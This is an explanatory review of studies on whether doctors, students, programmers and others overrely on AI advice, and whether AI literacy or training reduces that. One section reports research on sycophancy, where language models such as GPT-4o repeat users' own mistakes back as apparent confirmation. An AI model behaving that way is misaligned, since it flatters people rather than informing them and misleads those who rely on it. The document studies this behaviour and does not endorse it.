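A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a chatbot may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that can measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in about half of them the doctors could not see its suggestions.

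When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not. On these figures, about two-thirds of the matches among doctors who saw the suggestions would have happened without them. The assistant's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient, so if the doctor forgot to ask a question, both could make the same error. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

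The same problem affects a larger experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal, each with at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The advice contained GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planted errors, which makes the experiment more realistic than most.

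When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists' answers matched its right diagnoses 81% to 94% of the time and its wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time. Their discernment, the gap between those two rates, was at least 50 percentage points, compared with about 13 in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment. The radiologists would have reached some of the right diagnoses without GPT-4, but their knowledge still protected them.

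The radiologists did much worse when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. When the first one was wrong, they gave it as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That error of omission would be hard to avoid, because doctors themselves are trained to make such lists.

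But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its first choice was wrong for seven of the 20 patients when it gave a list, five when it gave a plain diagnosis, and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning. So the errors in the lists may have been harder to spot in themselves, as well as more persuasively presented.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who could see its answers. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were still 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience, and the reasoning also helped specialists on cases in their own specialty.

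### Weaker students gain more from AI

Beginners have more to learn from a chatbot but less knowledge to judge it with. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

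Accuracy rose overall, and the students who had done worst at first gained the most. Sixty-five students improved, 26 got worse, and 94 showed no change. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the students with no change did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence.

The influence ratings only weakly support that conclusion, because a student persuaded by the chatbot could truthfully call it influential whether or not it was right. The 26 students who got worse are better evidence, since they would presumably have kept their original ranking if they had recognised that the advice was bad.

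The larger gains among weaker students should also be interpreted with some caution. People who score badly on a first attempt partly because of bad luck tend to do better on the next one, and the strongest students had little room to improve. Some students may have improved just by thinking about the patient again, and no group did the second ranking without the chatbot for comparison.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found a similar pattern among doctors treating stroke. AI support raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists and from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists. Expert specialists did not clearly benefit, probably because they already made few mistakes.

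People who know less therefore seem to gain more from good advice and, as the junior radiology trainees did, lose more from bad advice. How often a chatbot is right heavily affects whether it helps a beginner, and has less effect on an expert's results.

### A disease that no doctor had seen

Medical training might also protect doctors by teaching them to weigh evidence about any disease. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested physicians with an invented illness, so that none could draw on what they already knew.

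In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

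The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, and their average rating was 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51.0 for the others.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. Another 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in members of the public.

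Feedback did not correct the physicians' beliefs, although it had helped people resist a bad advisor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Those participants learned directly that an answer was wrong, whereas the physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug. Their own treatment choices made that comparison difficult. In the first experiment, they withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, so they had little evidence of how such patients would recover without it.

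It may have been reasonable for the physicians to assume that someone had tested the labels. The experiments also had no comparison group with labels from a person, so labels of any kind might have the same effect. But the physicians had all the information they needed to see that the labels were wrong, and they did not use it despite their medical training.

### Knowing how to check and deciding to check

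Professionals often believe that they check a chatbot's answers. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. Most said that responsibility for decisions remained with the doctor, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI answer. Three admitted that they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an AI answer, and some thought younger or less experienced doctors were more likely to rely on AI too much.

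Doctors may copy chatbots less in practice than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and could not reliably tell them apart by statistical analysis. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians who ignored good advice would also have written ordinary notes, and the comparison did not test what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

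Unlike general reasoning ability, subject knowledge can reveal a factual error, such as a missed drug interaction. But this knowledge is narrow, and it did not help the physicians with an invented disease.

Experts notice some errors immediately, without having to decide to check. For example, a radiologist who reads that a lump has irregular, spiky edges will doubt an estimate that puts the risk of cancer at 10%. The senior trainees' strong results probably reflect this kind of recognition.

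Beginners may want to check a chatbot's answers but not know how. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes earlier research in which novice programmers struggled to verify code from language models and had long periods of over-reliance. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from a study of law students that AI helps most with well-defined tasks whose results lawyers can assess themselves. Because the participants were students, the study can't show how often practising lawyers would catch a chatbot's errors.

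Other errors look normal even to experts. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. An invented case can have a plausible name and citation, and no lawyer knows every real case, so the only way to catch it is to look it up. Any lawyer can do that in a few minutes, but nothing about the citations prompted these lawyers to check.

Checking can also be slow. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An expert who could find an error in an hour may accept it if they have only ten minutes. Someone who checks only the answers they doubt will also miss errors that look right. Routine checks, such as a pharmacist's check of every dose, don't depend on suspicion.

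## Do people who know more about AI rely on it less?

Knowing how chatbots fail could in principle help with any question, whereas a radiologist's training helps with scans but not with tax returns. People who know more about AI tend to be less eager to use it, and in one experiment with programmers they took less of its advice, including its good advice. It is not clear that AI literacy makes people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

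### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Researchers measure AI literacy by testing people or by asking them to rate themselves. Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, did both with 212 engineering students in their first week of classes at the University of Louisville. The test had 11 multiple-choice questions, including "Which of the following best describes 'Generative AI'?" and one about how a student should approach the information that generative AI provides for an assignment. For the self-rating, students said how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "I can skillfully use Generative AI tools to help me with my daily work."

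Students' self-ratings and test scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Students with more experience of generative AI rated themselves higher than less experienced students did (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they got fewer test questions right (55% against 60%).

That gap on the test is only about half a question. Also, more than half of the 101 people in the "experienced" group described their experience as moderate, and only nine chose one of the top two levels.

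The test was also unreliable. Its internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to different questions are related, was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The scores therefore contain a lot of noise, which makes real relationships look weaker. Correcting for the noise in both measures would raise the correlation only to about 0.11, although with 212 students the true figure could be as high as 0.3. Self-ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people know, though they may be slightly informative.

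Self-ratings seem to measure confidence as much as knowledge. Das and colleagues cite a survey in which some students who had never used a generative AI tool were confident they could use one well. They also cite the developers of the test they adapted, who found that its scores predicted students' performance on tasks with AI better than self-ratings did.

But a test score doesn't show what people do. When a question asks how to use AI for an assignment, almost anyone can work out that the right answer is to check the information. Choosing that answer takes seconds, while checking a real assignment might take an hour, so a student could get full marks and still copy whatever the chatbot wrote.

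### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

Most people expect those who know more about AI to be keener to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups, and between 64% and 74% of each group made that prediction. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

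The researchers then ran seven studies and mostly found the opposite. They used two literacy tests, one with 25 questions and one with 17. For the shorter test, they gave Claude and ChatGPT a published list of 17 AI competencies and had them write a question for each. Five of the studies measured individuals' literacy and their general attitude to AI. The correlations in this table follow from the test statistics that the researchers report:

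| Participants | What the researchers measured | Correlation with tested literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools over the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Openness to AI products in general | −0.07 |
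| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

These relationships are modest. Among the undergraduates, for example, someone who outscored 84% of the others on the test was only about 0.2 points below the average student on a five-point scale of willingness to use the chatbot. As in the Louisville result, people who had used AI more knew less about it.

In another study, which compared 27 countries, people in those with less AI expertise had more positive attitudes to AI products, even after adjustment for education, income and life expectancy. But a comparison of countries can't show whether, within each country, the people who knew less about AI had more positive attitudes.

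Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. They asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower AI literacy agreed more, and people who agreed more were also keener on AI. In the sample of 1,006 American adults, seeing AI as magical accounted for about a fifth of the link between low literacy and enthusiasm. In the study of 1,000 online participants, people with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable than those with higher literacy did, and were more afraid of its effects on humanity, so a higher opinion of AI's abilities doesn't explain their enthusiasm.

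The type of task also mattered. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a person to do various tasks. Less literate people were again keener on AI among those asked about tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, but more literate people were keener among those asked about tasks that need only abilities people and computers share, such as calculation. This supports the idea that AI seems less magical to people who know how it can be funny without having a sense of humour.

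Another possible explanation is careless answering. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it will score badly on the test and give middling ratings to everything. If careful people mostly want a person to write a funny story and a computer to do a calculation, careless people will seem keener than others on AI for the story and less keen on it for the calculation, which is the pattern the researchers found. If careful people mostly disagree that AI is magical, careless people will also seem more inclined to believe it. Tully and colleagues used attention checks to screen people out, so carelessness probably doesn't explain everything, but some of these checks were as easy as subtracting four from twelve.

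AI literacy scores may also partly reflect general knowledge or reasoning ability. In the study of 401 online workers, literacy scores correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. The link between low literacy and heavier AI use remained after the researchers allowed for general knowledge. But other studies of AI literacy have the same problem. If people who score well on an AI test reject more wrong answers, it may be because they know more about the subject or reason better.

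None of the seven studies tested whether people accept wrong answers. Willingness to use AI affects how often people encounter its errors, while overreliance depends on whether they accept them. A student who has a chatbot draft every essay may check its facts more carefully than one who consults it twice a year. The questionnaire for undergraduates came closest to measuring overreliance, because its options ranged from not using the chatbot at all to submitting its work as written, and included correcting any errors in its text before using it. But the researchers averaged the answers into a single score for willingness, and the students never had to find an error.

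### Programmers and flawed code

The experiment in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* did include wrong answers. According to its *Registered Reports* page, the journal BISE accepted the researchers' plan in January 2025, before they reported any results. Accepting a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose the analysis with the most interesting result.

Under the plan, each programmer does three short Python tasks and can revise their code after seeing GitHub Copilot's. They then learn how well their own code and Copilot's performed. Everyone gets good suggestions for the first and third tasks, but for the second, one group gets a good suggestion and the other gets a flawed one.

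One example task is to clean up a table of job advertisements by removing rows with missing information. In the flawed suggestion, Copilot's code refers to columns that don't exist, because Copilot has no access to the table and fills in likely column names. The programmers can see the table, so they can catch the error mostly by checking the column names carefully. Someone who knows that Copilot has no access to the table has a reason to check them.

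Programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice from the AI. The researchers write in their summary that this was especially true when the advice was bad, "but not exclusively". AI literacy therefore seems to have brought both better judgement and some general distrust. The study's title calls this mistrust beneficial, but the programmers also mistrusted some good code.

The effect was also small. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the published article, reports that the study included 542 American programmers, and that they took 3.5% less advice for each standard deviation increase in AI literacy. By comparison, programmers took 5.6% less advice when the suggestion was flawed than when it was good. Most of them evidently had trouble telling the difference, or didn't change their code much in either case.

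After the flawed suggestion, programmers also took 9.4% less advice on the next task, although that advice was good. Copilot's mistake reduced their use of a correct suggestion more than it reduced their use of the faulty one. Their greater wariness was reasonable, since they had learned by then that Copilot's code had failed, but avoiding a tool after one mistake may do more harm than the mistake itself.

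Leffrang and colleagues expected AI literacy to help programmers explain Copilot's error. A programmer who knows that Copilot lacked the column names can attribute the error to missing information, but one who doesn't may decide that Copilot is bad at programming. According to the consultancy's summary, programmers with more AI literacy did tend to attribute the error to missing information.

The researchers did not assign programmers their level of AI literacy, so other differences between the programmers could explain the results. They planned to adjust for coding skill, because good programmers may both know more about AI and notice more bugs, but they did not plan to measure general reasoning ability. They also planned to adjust for trust in AI. If literacy works partly by making people trust AI less, comparing people who trust it equally will miss part of literacy's effect.

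### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Evidence that familiarity with AI reduces reliance predates ChatGPT. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied clinicians who received recommendations from an AI system while choosing antidepressants. Those who described themselves as unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to make choices that matched the recommendations, according to *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*. This figure covers agreement in general, so it doesn't show that the clinicians who knew AI had better judgement. The clinicians also rated their own familiarity. If confident people say they are familiar with AI and also prefer their own choice of drug, confidence could account for some of the result.

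The relationship between AI knowledge and reliance may not be linear either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

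The researchers tested the idea on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers combined participants' knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it into a single background score from 0 to 1.

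The results seem to support the prediction. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that people with no AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for people with the most.

The evidence that switching falls at high background scores is weaker than the evidence that it rises at lower ones. The model's coefficients give a 16% switching rate only for someone with a perfect background score of 1, and nobody in the study scored above 0.9. At the highest scores in the study, the predicted rate is about 19%, roughly the same as for people with no background. The coefficients also put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. If the model is right, more background went with slightly more switching for most of the sample. The simple averages put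 the peak much lower, near the typical score of about 0.2. So there is some evidence that switching rises and then falls, but the data don't clearly show how much people need to know before they start relying on AI less.

The knowledge part of the score consisted of two quiz questions, and only 25 people answered both correctly, so it provides little evidence about people who know a lot about AI.

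Switching also doesn't always mean overreliance, because half of the recommendations were right. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds and had little AI background, about half of the switches that made a difference were to the right answer. The share rose to nearly 70% among those with more background. That would suggest better judgement rather than distrust, but few people had high background scores, so the result needs confirmation.

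### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at wrong advice separately. They gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, members of the public switched to it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for other differences.

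The cadets had an average AI knowledge score of 0.53, compared with 0.27 for the public. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that this training may explain why they did better. But AI background did not detectably predict who followed wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after the researchers controlled for it, so something else probably explains most of the gap.

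Many things could explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets had been through military training and a demanding selection process. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, so the cadets may have been better at the task or tried harder. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took part three years before the cadets and came from nine countries.

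The analysis could also have missed an effect of AI background. It tested whether overreliance rises or falls steadily as background increases. If overreliance rises at first and then falls, as Horowitz and Kahn proposed, the two trends could cancel out.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. If so, the cadets had better judgement and were not just more distrustful. But these percentages were supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, and they seem to include others. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds in total. The calculation covers 1,592, so it must include nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed.

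A person who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. This would explain the high rejection rates. If half of the advice was correct, members of the public "rejected" about 90% of that half. The figures don't show how often people turned down a helpful correction, so they can't show whether the cadets' resistance also led them to reject good advice.

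The cadets' responses to descriptions of the advisor are better evidence of judgement. The researchers sometimes described the AI system or analyst as extensively tested, and sometimes as still in testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the tested advisors, while the public made almost no distinction. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from it. Outside an experiment, paying attention to whether anyone has tested a system would be sensible.

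### Overestimating one's own score

Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident about the work they do with it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law-school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants. Scores were about three points higher with AI, but people overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

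One possible reason is that people who understand AI expect to use it well. They may be confident in their instructions to the chatbot and their ability to spot its mistakes, and so assume that any answer they don't find fault with is right. Another is that some people rate themselves highly in general. They would say both that they understand AI and that they did well on the problems, so self-rated literacy would go with overestimation even if knowledge of AI had no effect. The Louisville students show how easily this could happen, because those with more experience rated themselves higher while knowing slightly less.

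Misjudging one's score is different from accepting wrong answers. Suppose ChatGPT gets 15 of 20 problems right. Ann accepts all of its answers, including the five wrong ones, and correctly guesses that she got 15 right. Ben corrects three of the wrong answers and accepts the rest, so he gets 18 right, but he guesses 20. A study that measured only self-estimates would make Ann look better, even though she accepted more wrong answers than Ben.

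Overconfidence can still lead to overreliance later. If Ben believes he caught every error, he has little reason to ask a colleague to check his work, and he may check less carefully himself next time. Showing this would take another experiment, because participants estimated their scores in the same session in which they gave their answers.

People who use AI don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, people in the group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those in the other four groups by 0.53 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. People were also usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the chance that they were more confident in the right one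 was about 75% without AI and 70% with AI alone. The study didn't report results by AI literacy, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people with higher AI literacy misjudge their scores. But it does suggest that the four-point overestimate depends on the task or on how people use the AI.

### Why the results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether AI literacy helps, but they measured different things:

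| Study | Measure of AI knowledge | Outcome | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Test | Willingness to use AI | Were less willing, for most tasks |
| *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* | Published literacy scale | Use of good and flawed code | Used less of both, especially flawed code |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | Agreement with AI recommendations | Agreed less |
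| Horowitz and Kahn | Quiz, experience and familiarity | Switching after right or wrong advice | Switched most at moderate levels |
| Kahn and colleagues | Quiz, experience and familiarity | Switching to wrong advice | Showed no clear difference |
| Fernandes and colleagues | AI literacy | Estimates of their own scores | Were less accurate |

Someone can dislike AI and still believe a particular answer. AI literacy could lead people to ask chatbots less often without clearly helping them reject wrong answers, as enjoyment of thinking seemed to do in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

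Some of the results could also be reconciled if reliance rises as people first learn about AI, then falls as they learn more. People who had barely heard of AI in 2022 may have ignored its advice because they had no reason to believe it. Programmers who use AI tools are past that stage, so for them more knowledge would mean less reliance. If this is right, learning more about AI could be harmful for complete beginners. But this pattern is based on one survey from before ChatGPT, and very few adults today have never heard of AI.

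Self-rated AI literacy is harder to interpret than tested literacy because it also reflects confidence. Confident people may be more willing to overrule a chatbot's mistakes, but they may also overrule correct answers or stop checking too soon. This makes Yazan and colleagues' mixed result for self-rated chatbot literacy hard to interpret.

The study of programmers gives the best evidence on overreliance because it compared what people did with good and bad advice. It suggests that AI literacy makes people a little more cautious in general and a little better at rejecting errors. This benefit is much smaller than the one the senior radiology trainees seemed to get from knowing their subject.

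The kind of AI knowledge may matter more than the amount. A programmer who knows that Copilot can't see the data file has a reason to check the column names and can leave the rest of the code alone, while one who knows only that AI makes mistakes has equal reason to doubt every line. Questions about what generative AI is, or whether people should verify its output, mostly test this general knowledge, so people could score high without knowing where a particular tool is likely to go wrong.

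## Does teaching people about AI reduce overreliance?

Most of the studies of AI literacy described so far compared people who already differed in what they knew, so confidence, intelligence or subject knowledge could explain the results. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a randomly chosen group about AI and comparing it with an untaught group. Few have done so, mostly on a small scale. Their experiments suggest that a lesson can change how people use a chatbot, especially if it includes practice. There is much less evidence that it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

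### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read the full text, which explained how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write good instructions for it and where it goes wrong. It included screenshots of ChatGPT inventing facts and failing at simple logic, and ended with tips such as checking facts elsewhere. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described ChatGPT and its strengths. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

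Everyone then tried eight maths puzzles from a competition, at a level meant for students four or five years younger. With each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of a real GPT-4o answer, including its working. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Students either used ChatGPT's answer or chose their own from four options.

Some of the errors were easy to see. In a puzzle about five objects on a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams. Nineteen of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

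| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Accepted right answers | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 14.5 | 25.0 |

Students who read the full text accepted slightly fewer wrong answers but rejected nearly twice as many right ones, so their discernment was about ten points lower.

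Students with the full text probably solved fewer puzzles too. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with 25% for guessing. If both groups were equally good at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, students with the full text solved about 40% of the puzzles and the others about 48%. The design exaggerates this loss because the researchers left ChatGPT's answer out of the four options, so a student who rejected a right answer could not then choose it.

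With a better chatbot, such a lesson could lower students' scores even more. Suppose that the chatbot is right 95% of the time, that students accept its answers at the same rates as in the experiment, and that after rejecting an answer, whether or not it was right, they find the right one a third of the time. Those who had read the full text would get about 73% of the puzzles right and the others about 84%, compared with 95% for someone who accepted every answer.

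### What 36 students can show

The paper's title states that the text does not reduce overreliance, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Overreliance was 7.2 percentage points lower among students who read the full text, with a margin of error running from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The text could therefore have halved overreliance or increased it. The paper's p-value of 0.236 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for a reduction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.47.

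An experiment's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that, they need roughly this many people in each of two groups:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / size of effect)²

Overreliance had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points among these students. With 17 to 19 students in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 28 points, from 56% to 28%. If the text lowers overreliance by 7.2 points, an experiment of this size would detect that only about one time in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 260 students in each group.

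The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but its true size could be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

The text may have reduced students' acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, by about 12 points. Acceptance fell by 17.7 points for right answers and by 7.2 for wrong ones, but the difference between those drops could be due to chance. If students' acceptance of right answers is unrelated to their acceptance of wrong ones, the margin of error for the change in discernment runs from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 15.

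Puppart and Aru doubt that the students became more distrustful in general, because overreliance should then have fallen. But it did fall slightly, and it could have fallen by 12 points without the result being significant. General distrust would also have been a natural response to the text, because one of the screenshots showed ChatGPT failing at a puzzle from the same competition. That gave students a good reason to doubt all eight answers but didn't help them identify the four wrong ones.

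The researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. This removed careless readers from only one of the groups, which should have made the text look more effective than it was. However, the students could not follow the text's advice to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and tell it to solve problems step by step, because in the test they could only accept or reject a screenshot.

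### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) let students talk to the chatbot. It compared 76 students aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 from the same French school who had not.

In the workshop, students learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed common faults in chatbot answers, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt to type into a chatbot. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

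Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems on subjects the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained all the necessary information, and three left out something important, which made the chatbot likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. Students could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

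| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted weak prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop students rejected more weak prompts than the other students did, but hardly any more good ones. They accepted good prompts about 23 percentage points more often than weak ones, compared with 12.5 points for the other students. The workshop may have improved their judgement, but the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. The evidence for an increase in follow-up questions is much stronger, but it covers only weak prompts, so it doesn't show whether students also asked more questions when they didn't need to.

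The students' judgements of the answers are the study's closest measure of discernment. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a good prompt than from a weak one, and the odds ratio between the two kinds of prompt was 2.5 times as high among workshop students as among the others. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect the students' privacy, so they could not check each judgement against the answer the student saw. They relied instead on separate tests in which the weak prompts produced poor answers and the good prompts produced good ones.

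Workshop students may also have been better at replacing what they rejected. Students who had not attended scored about 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they used it, while workshop students scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced it. Being too sceptical does less harm if people can replace what they reject with something as good, which the Estonian students could seldom do with the puzzles.

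However, accepting a weak prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer. The workshop may have helped students mainly by getting them better answers from the chatbot, rather than by helping them reject bad ones. That is useful, but it wouldn't protect someone who asks a clear question and gets a false answer.

### How far to trust the workshop's results

The researchers couldn't assign students individually, so timetables determined which classes attended the workshop. Nobody measured how good the students already were at science. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place near the end of the school year. The workshop group therefore includes only students who were present for both the workshop and the test, while the other group only had to be present for the test. If diligent students are absent less often, this alone could raise the workshop group's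 scores.

Classmates also share teachers and habits, so 20 students from one class provide less information than 20 from different classes. The analysis accounted for each student doing several problems, but not for the grouping of students into classes. If each class had 20 students and 5% of the variation in results was between classes, the 116 students would provide about as much information as 60 assigned individually. The p-value for final scores would then rise from 0.04 to about 0.14, and the one for weak prompts from 0.02 to about 0.10. The difference in follow-up questions would still be significant.

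The workshop very probably made students ask more questions. It may also have raised their scores, but this is less certain, and the gain was only about one point out of 20.

### Teaching people to ask for disagreement

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It can make a chatbot's answer look like independent confirmation when the model has only repeated the user's mistake.

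Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach people to prevent this. Their 60 participants, who had little experience of chatbots, made rankings for four imaginary survival situations, two before the lesson and two after. Each time, they made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. People who began with worse rankings received worse advice, which often repeated their own mistakes.

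In the lesson, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. In a second video, 28 people got general tips on writing prompts, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence, all to discourage the chatbot from agreeing with them.

After the lesson against sycophancy, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a user's wrong choice in the same position in its own ranking (odds ratio 0.26, relative to the change in the other group). But the share of users' wrong choices that reappeared anywhere in its advice did not detectably change, and neither did the accuracy of people's final rankings. The researchers describe the advice as improved, but moving a wrong choice to a different position does not correct it, and they report no increase in the advice's accuracy.

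Even the reduction in copying may be partly a coincidence. On a related measure, GPT-4o's rankings already matched users' mistakes more closely before any teaching in the group that later got the sycophancy lesson, so there was more room for a decline. Because both groups watched the first video, the experiment also can't show whether just hearing about sycophancy helps.

Asking a chatbot for criticism may also lead people to abandon right answers, because a chatbot told to find fault may argue against a correct view as readily as a mistaken one. Future experiments should count how often this happens.

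### Lessons about other AI systems

Older experiments, mostly with simulated AI systems rather than chatbots, had more encouraging results. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance with a short text explaining that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and under-reliance with a text that took five minutes to read. If that result is reliable, their text improved readers' judgement rather than just making them more distrustful, and the Estonian text did not fail simply because it was short.

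*Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024) describes an experiment in which 111 people classified difficult images and could hand any of them over to an AI system. The group that first learned about AI was better at deciding which images to hand over and performed better as a result. Participants made this choice without first judging an answer from the AI, so the experiment tested whether people know when to use AI, not whether they can spot its errors.

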